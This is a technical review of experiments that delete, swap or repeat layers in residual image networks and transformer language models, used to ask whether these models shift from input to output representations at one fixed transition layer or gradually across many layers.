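# Layer deletion, skipping and reordering experiments as tests for a fixed transition layer

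## Layers, residual connections and what a fixed transition layer would predict

A deep neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a vector (a list of numbers), transforms it using weights set during training, and passes the result to the next layer. A large language model is a deep neural network that processes text. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position computes the probability of every possible next token. Small models have a dozen layers, and large ones have eighty or more.

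Since 2016, researchers have altered trained networks by deleting a layer, swapping two neighboring layers, shuffling the middle layers or running a stretch of layers twice, usually without retraining, and measured how much worse the network performs. One motive is practical, since a model that works without some of its layers takes less compute to run. The other is to find out what happens at each depth. A language model starts from a vector that represents the current token and has to end with one that encodes a prediction of the next token. Somewhere in between, the vectors must change from describing the input to preparing the output. This change might happen at one particular layer, always the same one in a given model, or it might be spread over many layers that can partly substitute for each other.

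### The residual update

Nearly all deep networks now have residual connections: a layer's input also travels past the layer unchanged, and the layer only adds something to it. He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, wrote this for image-recognition networks as

x(l+1) = x(l) + f_l(x(l))

where x(l) is the vector that enters layer l and f_l(x(l)) is the update that the layer computes from it. Apply the equation layer after layer and the final vector turns out to be a sum, the starting vector x(0) plus the updates of all the layers. A plain network has no such bypass. There x(l+1) = f_l(x(l)), and the output is a chain in which every layer transforms whatever the previous one produced.

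In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, the update has two parts. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) gives the usual form. The layer normalizes a copy of its input (brings it to a standard size), runs the copy through attention, which fetches information from other tokens, and adds the result to the input. Then it normalizes a copy of the sum, runs that through a feed-forward network, which treats each token separately, and adds the result to the sum. The update f_l is the two results added together. The running total that all layers add to is the residual stream, and its value for one token after a given layer is a hidden state. After the last layer, the model normalizes the hidden state and multiplies it by an "unembedding" matrix to get a score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores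 into probabilities.

The terms in the sum are not independent, because each layer computes its update from the total so far. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) make this point in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, after starting from the intuition that any one term in a sum could be removed with little effect. How strongly the terms depend on each other has to be measured.

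### Deletion, swap and repetition

Take two neighboring layers with updates A and B, and let x be the hidden state that enters the lower one. The intact pair computes

x + A(x) + B(x + A(x)).

Deleting the lower layer leaves

x + B(x).

When layer A is deleted from a residual network, the hidden state x still reaches the upper layer, B, along the residual connection. It lacks A's contribution but is still the kind of vector that the stream carries. In a plain network the pair computes B(A(x)), and deletion leaves B(x), so B works on a vector from the wrong stage and nothing else gets through to the output. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) ran the deletion test on both kinds of image network in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*. They describe the difference in terms of paths, since deletion cuts the only path through a plain network but just half of the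 many paths through a residual one.

Deleting layer A leaves the residual path open, but the model may still give a bad answer because layer B was trained on inputs of the form x + A(x) and now gets x. Gromov and colleagues call this the mismatch, and expect it to be harmless when A(x) is small compared with x. They also expect it to cascade, since every later layer computes from the altered stream. Deleting an earlier layer therefore affects more layers.

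A swap runs the two layers in exchanged order:

x + B(x) + A(x + B(x)).

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, swap every adjacent pair of layers in a model, one pair at a time. When layer A and the layer after it, B, are swapped, both still make their updates, but B's input no longer includes A's update and A's input now includes B's. If neither update depends much on what the other layer adds, the order hardly matters. So a swap tests whether neighboring layers depend on each other, while a deletion tests whether the network needs a layer's update at all.

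A repetition experiment runs a layer, or a contiguous block of layers, more than once with the same weights. If the block turns a hidden state x into G(x), running it twice gives G(G(x)). No layer is missing, but on the second pass the block's bottom layer receives a hidden state that has already been through its top layer. With a long block, this tests whether hidden states from two quite different depths are similar enough for the same weights to handle both.

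### Measuring what an alteration does

Accuracy is the share of questions, or of next tokens, that the altered model gets right. Lad and colleagues also count how often its top choice agrees with that of the original model, which requires no answer key. Both measures depend only on the model's top choice. Loss is a finer measure. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over a text. The choice of measure matters a good deal when looking for a transition. When Gromov and colleagues removed more and more layers from language models and then repaired the remainder with a short training run, accuracy on a multiple-choice exam fell abruptly to chance, while loss rose slowly and steadily through the same point.

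The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two whole distributions. If the original model gives token v the probability p(v) and the altered model gives it q(v), then

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(v) · log( p(v) / q(v) ),

summed over the vocabulary. It is zero only when the two agree everywhere. Suppose the original splits its probability 80 to 20 between two tokens and the altered model splits it 60 to 40. The top choice is the same, so accuracy registers nothing, while the KL divergence is about 0.13 bits.

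These measures use only the model's output. To study the middle layers, researchers often use the logit lens, which applies the model's final step (normalization and unembedding) to a middle layer's hidden state to get a provisional prediction. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) shows that this is equivalent to setting the updates of all later layers to zero. The logit lens is therefore itself a deletion experiment and has the same mismatch. In the paper's example from GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gives no interpretable predictions before layer 21. Belrose and colleagues then trained a correction for each layer, a linear map plus a constant that translates the layer's hidden states into the format of the final layer. With this "tuned lens", interpretable predictions appeared earlier, so the apparent transition at layer 21 was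 at least partly an artifact of the logit lens.

Similarity measures compare hidden states with each other and need no vocabulary. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles. Between the input and the output of a layer, it tells how far the layer has turned the vector. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, brought into this field, compares two layers over a whole set of examples. It first works out how similar every pair of examples is within each layer, then compares the two resulting tables. If the rows of X and Y hold the two layers' vectors for the same examples, with the average subtracted, the linear version is

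CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the root of the sum of squared entries. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) gives the plain reading: CKA is a cosine between the two centered tables, from 0 to 1.

CKA ignores rotation and overall scale, which helps in comparing separately trained networks but is a problem here. If a layer rotated all hidden states in the same way, the CKA between its input and output would be exactly 1, even though the rotation could severely disrupt the later layers, whose weights are fixed. Conversely, Davari et al. (2023), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, found easy ways to change the CKA value without substantially changing what a model does. A few extreme coordinates can also dominate a similarity map. Belrose and colleagues found that layer 4 of Pythia 12B introduces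 two outlier dimensions that dominate the comparison between layers. With those two removed, the hidden states change smoothly with depth.

### Three hypotheses

Stating the hypotheses exactly requires a score for how far a hidden state has moved from input to output. In *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift*, Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) provide a usable score by projecting each hidden state onto the line from the current token's vector, at 0, to the next token's vector, at 1. Here, s(l) denotes this score, or any other with the same purpose, after layer l.

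The *transition layer* hypothesis is that a given model has one layer k, the same for nearly all texts and tokens, where s is low before layer k and high after it, and layer k's own update causes the rise. The *transition band* hypothesis is that s rises within a short run of neighboring layers, also at a fixed depth in the model, and no layer in the run accounts for most of the rise. The *diffuse change with redundancy* hypothesis is that s rises over much of the stack, that layers contribute overlapping parts of the rise and can partly make up for a missing layer, and that the depth at which s crosses any chosen value varies with the token and the text.

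| Hypothesis | Deleting one layer | Swapping neighbors across the supposed boundary | Repeating a block that spans it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transition layer | Severe damage at layer k, much less at the layers around it | Severe damage at this pair, little at other middle pairs | Severe damage, while blocks wholly on one side of k do little |
| Transition band | Moderate damage at several neighboring layers, no single peak | Some damage, similar for the pairs within the band | Severe damage if the block contains the whole band, milder if it contains a part |
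| Diffuse change with redundancy | Little damage at almost any middle layer, more as deletions add up | Little damage, no worse than at other middle pairs | Damage that grows with the length of the block, wherever it starts |

The rows differ mainly in how the effects vary with depth, so testing a single layer cannot distinguish between them, even if the effect is large. The repetition column also assumes that a hidden state above layer k no longer contains enough of the input description for the lower layers to work on. This assumption could be wrong, because in a residual network the starting vector stays in the sum unless some layer cancels it. A network whose transition layer only adds a prediction, and erases nothing, might tolerate repetition fairly well.

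Measurements on unaltered models have not settled whether there is a fixed transition layer. Lys and colleagues place the shift from the current token to the next at around layer 17 of 26 in Gemma-2-2B, but they find no sharply defined layer, and the depth varies by token. In their sample passage, the hidden state at "musical" still decodes to "musical" at layer 20, while the hidden state at the next word, "chord", already decodes to the word after it, "into", at layer 18. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) defines a transition layer for tasks with fixed answer options, as the first layer at which the tuned lens ranks all the options above every other token. This definition agreed with a causal test (copying hidden states from one run into another) in three models but failed in Llama 3 8B, partly because "neutral" stayed among the top guesses in a task whose only options were "positive"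 and "negative".

The best case for a sharp boundary comes from Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*. They gave three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters small sums with months, such as which month comes four months after May. Pushing the hidden state at the starting month toward a different month changed the answer in roughly the first two thirds of the layers, while pushing the hidden state at the last token toward a different answer worked in the last third. The same sharp switch appeared with days of the week and clock times, though the geometry of the hidden states changed more gradually. But the two interventions act on different tokens. Once attention has copied the month to the last position, changing it at the old position can no longer affect the answer. The sharp switch may therefore show when information moves between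 tokens, without showing how any one hidden state changes form.

The methods also give different locations for the transition. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) combines CKA with several other measures to study Llama 3.1 8B, which is also one of Haim and McNamee's models. It finds an initial transition that is largely over by layer 4, followed by an intermediate regime that lasts until the final layers, with no boundary two thirds of the way through the layers.

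### From damage to location

Deleting, swapping and repeating layers have the advantage of acting directly on the model's computation. But drawing conclusions about a transition layer from the results requires two inferences, and both need justification.

A network may fail without a layer even if that layer isn't where its representation shifts from input to output. Lad and colleagues found that removing a language model's first layer was catastrophic, but they concluded that this layer works as an extension of the embedding, the step that turns tokens into vectors, and nobody takes it for the point where the model starts preparing its output. A layer can also be indispensable while changing very little. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) compared cosine similarity with the actual drop in performance after deletion, for three models and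 ten tasks. The two were somewhat correlated, but in many cases removing a layer that had barely changed the hidden state's direction did substantial harm. The paper's explanation is a snowball effect, in which later layers amplify a slight change. Some layers matter because they set up extreme values or keep the residual stream at a workable scale, which has little to do with input and output.

The other inference, that nothing changes at a layer if the network copes without it, fails when layers are redundant. If two layers can each carry out the same step, deleting either one does no harm but deleting both does, so testing only single deletions would miss the step. Lad and colleagues cite evidence of self-repair, in which later components compensate for a missing one. A coarse measure can also hide a change, as in the 80-to-20 example above, where the prediction shifted but accuracy stayed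 the same. A flat deletion curve is therefore compatible with a transition layer that has a backup, and ruling that out requires deleting layers in groups and measuring the effect on the full output distribution.

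## Deleting and shuffling blocks in image networks, 2016 to 2017

The best-known early deletion experiments used image-recognition networks. Unlike language models, these networks have a few transitions at depths their designers chose, so deleting layers should reveal those transitions if it can reveal a fixed transition at all. A residual image network, or ResNet, works on a grid of positions with a vector at each one. Its transitions are two or three downsampling blocks, which halve the height and width of the grid and lengthen the vectors. The run of blocks between two such points is called a stage.

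The main network of Veit and colleagues has 110 layers by the usual count, which includes every convolution (an operation that combines values from neighboring positions). These layers include 54 residual blocks of two convolutions each. A block has its own residual connection, so it corresponds to one layer of a transformer. The blocks form three stages of 18. From stage to stage, the grid of positions shrinks from 32×32 to 16×16 to 8×8, while the vector at each position grows from 16 to 32 to 64 numbers. Veit and colleagues trained this network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and a second network, with 66 blocks and 200 layers, on the larger pictures and 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Their control was a 15-layer VGG network, which has no residual connections. They gave all its layers the same width so that they could remove any one of them. They dropped no layers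 during training, so none of the networks had been trained to tolerate deletions.

### One block, then many

Deleting any single layer of the VGG network brought it down to chance, which with ten classes means an error of about 90 percent. In the 54-block residual network, deleting a block made no noticeable difference in nearly all cases. The only visible peaks were at the downsampling blocks, and they were modest. The ImageNet network gave similar results, with more damage at the downsampling blocks. (Language models show much the same resilience to losing a middle layer.)

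The contrast with VGG does not isolate the effect of the residual connection, because the networks also differ in depth. The VGG network has 15 layers, while the residual network has 54 blocks. In *Multi-level Residual Networks from Dynamical Systems View*, Chang, Meng and colleagues (2017) measured the average size of a block's update in ResNets of different depths and found that it was roughly inversely proportional to the number of blocks. They explain the harmless deletions by size alone, because most updates in a 110-layer ResNet are tiny compared with the vectors that enter the blocks.

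When Veit and colleagues deleted several blocks at random, the error rose smoothly with the number removed. With ten of the 54 blocks gone, it was around 20 percent, roughly triple the intact network's 6.10 percent, though they call this a slight drop in performance. With twenty blocks gone, the drop was severe.

Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, reset blocks to their initial random weights instead of deleting them, and found the same gap between single and joint damage. In a 152-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, resetting one block raised the error from 8.54 to 8.74 percent on average, excluding the first block of each stage. The network performed badly when they reset all the individually robust layers together, but it tolerated the joint resetting of a well-chosen half. Resilience also depended on the task and the depth. On ImageNet, resetting one block of a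 50-layer ResNet raised the error from 34.74 to 38.54 percent on average, and in smaller networks many ordinary blocks became sensitive. The clearest cases of resilience are deep networks on a fairly easy task, so it is too general to say that residual networks survive the loss of any block.

### Shuffling within stages

In the third experiment, Veit and colleagues swapped random pairs of blocks. They measured the disorder with Kendall's tau, which is the share of all block pairs still in their original order minus the share whose order has flipped. It is 1 for the original order and −1 for a complete reversal. As tau fell, the error rate again rose smoothly.

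Two blocks can be swapped only if their vectors and grids have the same size, so Veit and colleagues swapped blocks only within a stage. They also left the downsampling blocks in place. In a network with three stages of 18 blocks, about two thirds of all pairs consist of blocks from different stages, and no permitted swap can reverse the order of those pairs. Even if the blocks in every stage were in reverse order, tau over the whole network would still be about 0.4. Veit and colleagues describe the shuffle as moving high-level transformations ahead of low-level ones, but this can be true only of levels within a stage. The experiment did not test what a block from the third stage would do to a hidden state from the first.

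Order can still matter when error rises smoothly. *I Dropped a Neural Net* (2026) turns the finding into a puzzle of reconstructing a 48-block ResNet from its separated, unlabeled layers and 10,000 data points. The puzzle makes sense only if the original order works better than the alternatives. But a nearly correct order must also work nearly as well, or a search would have little information to guide it.

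### Counting paths

Veit and colleagues explain all three results with what they call the unraveled view. Take three blocks with updates f₁, f₂ and f₃ and an input y₀. Each block adds its update to what it receives:

y₁ = y₀ + f₁(y₀)

y₂ = y₁ + f₂(y₁)

y₃ = y₂ + f₃(y₂)

Substituting the first two lines into the third gives

y₃ = y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)) + f₃( y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)) ).

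At each block, data can go through the update or around it, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths from input to output. One avoids all the blocks, three go through a single block (1, 2 or 3), three go through two (1–2, 1–3 or 2–3) and one goes through all three. Deleting block 2 leaves

y₃ = y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₃(y₀ + f₁(y₀)),

which has four paths: around everything, through 1, through 3, and through 1 and then 3. In general n blocks make 2ⁿ paths and each deletion halves the number. Ten deletions from 54 blocks leave 2⁴⁴ paths, about a thousandth of the original collection. (The paper puts it at a millionth, which is a slip.)

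Veit and colleagues compare the network to an ensemble, a group of separately trained networks whose predictions are averaged. Removing a few members from a large ensemble hardly hurts it, and its performance declines smoothly as more are removed. The rest of the argument concerns path length. More than 95 percent of the paths through the 54-block network go through 19 to 35 blocks. But the gradient, the signal that adjusts the weights in training, fades as a path gets longer. They found that nearly all of it comes through paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up only 0.45 percent of the total. To check that the long paths were unnecessary, they trained a new network with just 23 randomly chosen blocks active at a time, so that training used mostly short paths. Its error was 5.96 percent, not significantly different from the original network's 6.10 percent.

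Deletion mostly destroys the long paths. Of the paths that go through x of n blocks, the share that survives d deletions is

C(n − d, x) / C(n, x),

where C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose x blocks out of n. With ten of 54 blocks gone, about 34 percent of the five-block paths survive and 10 percent of the ten-block paths, but fewer than one in 2,000 of those with 27 blocks. With twenty gone, the first two figures fall to about 9 and 0.5 percent, which fits the severe drop at that point.

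If the network literally worked as a committee of paths, that would be strong evidence against a transition layer. A path of 5 to 17 blocks is more likely to skip any given block than to include it, so most of the effective paths would have to work without the transition.

### Why the paths are not independent voters

A block applies a nonlinear function to the sum of the paths, not to each path separately. *Wider or Deeper* (Wu, Shen and van den Hengel, 2016) raised this objection within months. In a network of two blocks, the second block computes f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)). The path picture would need this to equal f₂(y₀) + f₂(f₁(y₀)), which it generally does not when f₂ is nonlinear. For example, take the common function that keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. Applied to 3 and −2 separately, it gives 3 and 0, which add up to 3, but applied to their sum it gives 1. Wu and colleagues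 conclude that n blocks yield n + 1 separate terms, so the ensemble grows linearly with depth, not exponentially. Even these terms are not independent of each other.

Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, rescue part of the idea. They multiply every update by a small factor λ and expand the result in powers of λ. For an input z and updates F₁ to Fₙ the expansion begins

z + λ Σ Fᵢ(z) + λ² Σ Fⱼ′(z) Fᵢ(z) + …,

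where the second sum runs over pairs with i before j. The λ terms really are separate contributions, one for each block. The λ² terms belong to pairs of blocks, but they contain only Fⱼ′, a linear approximation of the later block, where the path picture would have the block itself applied to Fᵢ(z). The terms after that are much harder to interpret. So the ensemble reading is a decent approximation when updates are small, and Dherin and Munn themselves call the analogy inexact because the paths share their weights.

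Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the reading directly in *Do ResNets Route?*. They ran ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 on ImageNet pictures with every possible combination of blocks deleted, which gives 256 combinations for ResNet-18's 8 blocks and 65,536 for ResNet-34's 16. If each combination's output were an independent vote, adding or averaging the outputs should give something like the intact network's prediction. The combined output and the intact network had the same top choice for 0.6 percent of pictures in ResNet-18 and at most 2.5 percent in ResNet-34.

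Yan and colleagues also computed how much of the output depends on groups of blocks acting together. For two blocks, this interaction is the output with both, minus the output with only the first, minus the output with only the second, plus the output with neither. The calculation for larger groups likewise removes the contributions of all smaller groups within them. The interactions were strongest for groups of five blocks in ResNet-18 and ten in ResNet-34. Groups of up to three made up only about 14 percent of the total in ResNet-18. Shrinking every update in that network by a fifth changed its top prediction for 27 percent of the pictures, so the blocks are quite finely tuned to each other. However, these networks are far shallower than the one with 54 blocks, and most of the 65,536 combinations lack many blocks. The analysis therefore mainly describes heavily damaged networks, and it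 is consistent with a deep network hardly changing when it loses one block.

The deletion results do not depend on the ensemble interpretation, but they do not show that the blocks contribute independently. Several blocks can jointly change the representation in a way that none of them could alone, even if deleting any one of them reduces performance only slightly.

### The downsampling blocks

The downsampling blocks are the closest thing in these networks to known transition layers, because they change the format of the hidden state. The deletion test picks them out, which is some reassurance that it can detect a transition at all, and the peaks are where they would be expected under the first hypothesis. But the damage was modest, partly because of the procedure.

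In a downsampling block the residual connection cannot pass the input x along unchanged, because input and output have different sizes. It therefore contains a projection, a simple linear map that brings x into the new format, and the block computes

P(x) + f(x),

where P is the projection and f the usual nonlinear update. Veit and colleagues deleted f(x) and left P(x) in place. They had to, since without it the next block would receive a hidden state of the wrong size and could not run. The change of format thus took place in every one of their experiments. The peaks measure only the loss of the nonlinear update that goes with it, so they say little about how much the network depends on the transition as a whole.

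Training can change even this dependence. Veit and colleagues repeated the single-block deletions on a network trained with stochastic depth, a method that skips random blocks during training. This network was only slightly more resilient overall, and the improvement was confined to the downsampling blocks.

The peaks could also reflect the size of each block's update. Chang and colleagues found that in a 110-layer ResNet, the first block of each stage makes a large update and the rest make tiny ones. Deleting a downsampling block may therefore hurt performance more simply because it removes a larger update, though I would not rely heavily on this explanation.

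The first block of the first stage also makes a large update, but it does not downsample, and Veit and colleagues saw no noticeable damage when they deleted it.

*Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets* (2016) removed some of the filters inside each block, rather than whole blocks, in ResNets of 34, 56 and 110 layers. The first and last blocks of a stage were more sensitive to this pruning than those in between. Sensitive blocks on both sides of a stage boundary look more like a short transition band than a single transition layer.

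### Refinement within a stage

Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks Learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, offer a rival to the ensemble reading, which they say does not explain how a block can work properly when deletions keep changing its input. They propose that all the blocks in a stage work on the same features, with the first making a rough estimate and the later ones improving it. A new level of representation arises only between stages, at the projection. If a block in the middle of a stage is deleted, the next one receives a somewhat worse estimate of the same features and can still improve it. Shuffling is tolerable for the same reason.

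Part of their evidence comes from highway networks, a slightly older design in which the network learns how much of its input each layer should replace. A highway layer computes

H(x) · T(x) + x · (1 − T(x)),

where H(x) is the new content and T(x) is a gate between 0 and 1. Setting the gate to 0 makes the layer copy its input, which amounts to deleting it. Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015), in *Training Very Deep Networks*, did this to each layer of two 50-layer networks. In the one trained on MNIST, a simple set of handwritten digits, the early layers mattered but layers 15 to 45 had almost no effect. In the one trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of photographs, removing any of the first 40 or so layers did noticeable harm. They measured this on the training images only. Still, the same design gave two very different deletion curves, so the depth at which layers stop mattering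 depends on what the network has to learn.

Which blocks matter may also depend on the image. In the CIFAR-100 network, most gates were active on average, but each image used only a few, and different images used different ones. Veit and colleagues deleted the same blocks for all images, and *BlockDrop* (2017) similarly objects that the best blocks to drop differ from image to image. A deletion curve averaged over many images can completely hide these differences.

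Greff and colleagues also ran a test of their own. If aᵢᵏ is the value of feature i after block k, and Aᵢ is the value that the stage is working toward, their hypothesis requires

E[aᵢᵏ − Aᵢ] = 0,

meaning that the estimates are right on average at every block. On 5,000 ImageNet pictures, a 50-layer ResNet came close to this in its first three stages, while the fourth underestimated. The spread of the errors also shrank from block to block. This is weaker support than it seems. An update can average zero over many pictures and still replace a feature with an unrelated one. And if the stage's last output stands in for the unknown Aᵢ, the spread will tend to shrink even when the updates are random, simply because fewer of them remain.

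A later experiment bears more directly on the claim that new representations arise between stages. In *Towards an Optimal Control Perspective of ResNet Training*, Püttschneider, Heilig and colleagues (2025) trained the 54-block design on CIFAR-10 with an extra penalty for wrong predictions at intermediate blocks. They obtained these predictions by skipping all later updates, much as the logit lens does. Accuracy leveled off within a stage and improved at the start of the next, as Greff and colleagues would expect. But when every block had vectors of the same length, these steps disappeared and accuracy leveled off after about 12 blocks. Keeping only the first 12 blocks then gave 91.26 percent accuracy, against 91.64 percent for all 54. In the standard design, the same cut reduced accuracy from 92.91 to 78.64 percent. The steps therefore seem to come from the added width at each boundary,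 not from a transition that deep networks develop without a change in width. However, the extra penalty itself pushes a network to form predictions early. Under ordinary training, only the final output fitted the data well.

### Which blocks change the representation

In *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, Jastrzebski, Arpit and colleagues (2017) found that lower blocks change the representation and higher blocks in the same network refine it. On CIFAR-10, they compared four designs that differ in how many convolutions the main path has outside the residual blocks.

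| Design | Blocks | Convolutions outside the blocks | Effect of deleting the first block |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 54 | 3 | Mild |
| Wide ResNet | 12 | 3 | Mild |
| Single-representation ResNet | 10 | 1 | Catastrophic |
| Average-pooling ResNet | 30 | 1 | Catastrophic |

In the last two designs, the first few blocks made large updates, up to twice the size of their input, while most higher blocks made small ones and could be deleted safely. The number of blocks does not explain the pattern, since the wide network has only 12 and the pooling network has 30. Jastrzebski and colleagues argue that the network has to change the representation early on. Convolutions outside the blocks make this change if there are enough of them, and otherwise the first blocks make it. A deletion test on ResNet-110 leaves those outside convolutions in place, so its flat curve partly reflects the fact that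 the experimenters could not delete them.

To show what refinement means, they approximated the loss after a block with update F and input h:

L(h + F(h)) ≈ L(h) + F(h) · ∂L/∂h.

The update lowers the loss if the last product is negative. It was negative on average for all blocks, most clearly for the higher ones. Accuracy measured after each block of the final stage also rose gradually, with no single block responsible for the gain.

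Jastrzebski and colleagues tested repetition but not shuffling, for which they cite Veit and colleagues. They ran the last block of ResNet-110 another 20 times, scaling down the updates because the hidden states otherwise grew out of control. Accuracy then rose from 43 to 53 percent on borderline test pictures, those where the network was nearly undecided. There were only about 51 such pictures, so the network classified about five more correctly, and loss on the whole test set increased.

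They also trained networks in which all blocks from the fifth onward in each stage share one set of weights. This worked badly at first because the hidden states again grew too large, but giving each block its own normalization helped. With that change, the shared ResNet-110 reached a test error of 6.62 percent on CIFAR-10, compared with 6.99 for an ordinary 38-layer network with about as many weights and 6.13 for the unshared ResNet-110, which has three times as many. On CIFAR-100 the shared network had no advantage over the 38-layer one (29.94 against 29.66 percent), and the unshared network was clearly better at 27.54. Later blocks in a stage can therefore do much, but not all, of their work with the same weights, and the loss from sharing was larger on the harder task. Because weights were shared only within stages, the experiment does not show whether one set of weights could serve on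 both sides of a stage boundary.

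## Deleting and swapping single layers in language models

The hidden state in a language model has the same length at every depth, so there is no equivalent of the downsampling blocks in image networks. Researchers can therefore delete or move any layer without leaving behind a projection that does part of its work. If a language model has a transition layer, it formed during training, and researchers don't know its depth in advance.

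Belrose and colleagues were, as far as they knew, the first to repeat the deletion test of Veit and colleagues on a transformer, in an appendix to their 2023 paper on the tuned lens. They deleted one layer at a time from Pythia 6.9B, an open model with 32 layers, and measured the loss on text from the Pile, a large public collection of training text. Only the first layer proved crucial. Deleting any other layer increased the loss almost imperceptibly, though small increases may be hard to see on a plot whose axis has to fit the first layer's loss.

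Belrose and colleagues say the first layer was exceptionally important in the image networks too. This is true of the two designs of Jastrzebski and colleagues with only one convolution outside the blocks, but not of the 54-block ResNet. A transformer also has little before its first layer, just a table that assigns each token a vector.

The same appendix repeats Jastrzebski's test of refinement, which checks whether a layer's update points in a direction that lowers the loss. In Pythia 6.9B, the updates did so at least 95 percent of the time at every layer. The cosines were small, at most 0.05, but those for random vectors of the same length rarely exceed 0.0006. By this measure, all 32 layers make some progress toward the output, which fits a gradual change better than a single transition.

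### Every layer of sixteen models

In the 2025 revision of their paper, Lad and colleagues tested 16 models from five families: GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. The models have 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters (trained weights) and 12 to 48 layers. For each pair of adjacent layers, they ran the model once with the two layers swapped and once with the lower one deleted, so that each swap could be compared with a deletion. Each run used a million tokens from the Pile, with no retraining.

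The altered models kept 72 to 95 percent of their original accuracy in predicting the next token. This range must exclude changes to the first layer, which did far more damage. It also covers very different cases, since one layer is 8 percent of the layers in the smallest GPT-2 and 2 percent in the largest. At the low end, a model missing one layer still works but loses 28 percent of its correct predictions, which makes it much worse.

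Deleting or swapping the first layer ruined the predictions of every model. The predictions had very high entropy, with probability spread thinly over many tokens rather than concentrated on one constant token, as one would expect if the later layers no longer had the information identifying the current token. Swapping the last two layers caused a similar failure in some model families, but left the predictions of the GPT-2 models largely unchanged. The middle layers tolerated both deletion and swapping.

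Lad and colleagues plot KL divergence and agreement with the intact model's top prediction, for both deletion and swapping, only for GPT-2 and Pythia. For all 16 models, they report scores on two multiple-choice benchmarks and one in which the model supplies the last word of a passage. These scores show a similar trend, but they are a coarser measure and could miss a modest peak in the middle.

In the models with detailed curves, neither test shows the peak that a transition layer should produce.

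### Why a swap does less harm than a deletion

In the middle of the stack, swapping two layers did less damage than deleting one. Lad and colleagues take this as a sign that some of the model's operations are commutative, meaning their order makes no difference, though they say this needs further experiments. A small calculation shows that swaps can be fairly harmless even when order matters.

Suppose that the hidden state has just two numbers and that two neighboring layers compute linear updates, given by the matrices

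A = [[0, 0.1], [0, 0]] and B = [[0, 0], [0.1, 0]].

Suppose two layers act on a pair of numbers that starts at (1, 1). Layer A adds a tenth of the second number to the first, and layer B adds a tenth of the first number to the second. In the normal order, layer A produces (1.1, 1) and layer B turns this into (1.1, 1.11). In the swapped order, layer B produces (1, 1.1) and layer A turns this into (1.11, 1.1), so each number differs from the normal result by 0.01. Deleting layer A gives (1, 1.1), where the first number differs from the normal result by 0.1.

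In general, with I for the matrix that leaves a vector unchanged, the two orders give

(I + B)(I + A) = I + A + B + BA

(I + A)(I + B) = I + A + B + AB.

Both orders contain the full updates A and B and differ only by BA − AB, which here is [[−0.01, 0], [0, 0.01]]. Deletion leaves I + B, which omits A and its entry of 0.1. The entries of BA and AB are small because they come from multiplying two small numbers. If updates are a fraction ε of the hidden state, a deletion causes an error of around ε and a swap an error of around ε². With entries of 1 instead of 0.1, both errors have size 1.

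A and B do not commute, but swapping them does only a tenth as much harm as deletion. Small updates can therefore explain the experimental results without any special commutativity in the middle layers. For the same reason, swapping is a less sensitive test for a transition layer than deletion. If layer k makes a modest update and its neighbor depends only weakly on that update, swapping the two will do little harm even if layer k changes the representation in an important way.

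The calculation assumes that layers are linear, which real layers are not, and that each layer responds weakly to what the other adds. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, show that the response can be strong. In five of the seven model families they studied, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, a layer's update partly reverses the update of the layer before it. The cosine similarity between the two updates averages about −0.2, so if they were equally long, the second would cancel about a fifth of the first. Layers further apart do not oppose each other this way. The pattern is clearest in the first two thirds of the stack, and it develops during training.

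Patrawala and colleagues also scaled a layer's update up or down before the next layer received it. The next layer opposed larger updates more strongly, so its opposition is a response to the update. Of the directions in which the first layer's update was strongest, the next layer almost completely reversed many and reinforced others. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer adds several candidate features and the next removes the wrong ones after gathering more context, but they did not test this idea.

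When two such layers are swapped, the correcting layer runs before the layer it corrects, so that layer's proposals enter the stream uncorrected. Swaps should therefore hurt more in these families than the linear example suggests. Lad and colleagues' detailed swap curves do not test this, because GPT-2 is one of the two families without the correction pattern and Patrawala and colleagues did not check Pythia for it.

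### Four proposed stages

Lad and colleagues combine their deletions and swaps with several measurements on unaltered models, and propose that language models work in four stages.

| Stage | Proposed work | Evidence from altered models | Evidence from unaltered models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Joining tokens into words and names | Catastrophic damage at the first layer | Attention mostly to nearby tokens |
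| Feature engineering | Building features such as the sense of a word | Little damage | Probes for word sense do best near the middle, while the logit lens shows no clear prediction |
| Prediction ensembling | Turning features into likely next tokens | Little damage | Logit-lens predictions narrow, and prediction neurons appear |
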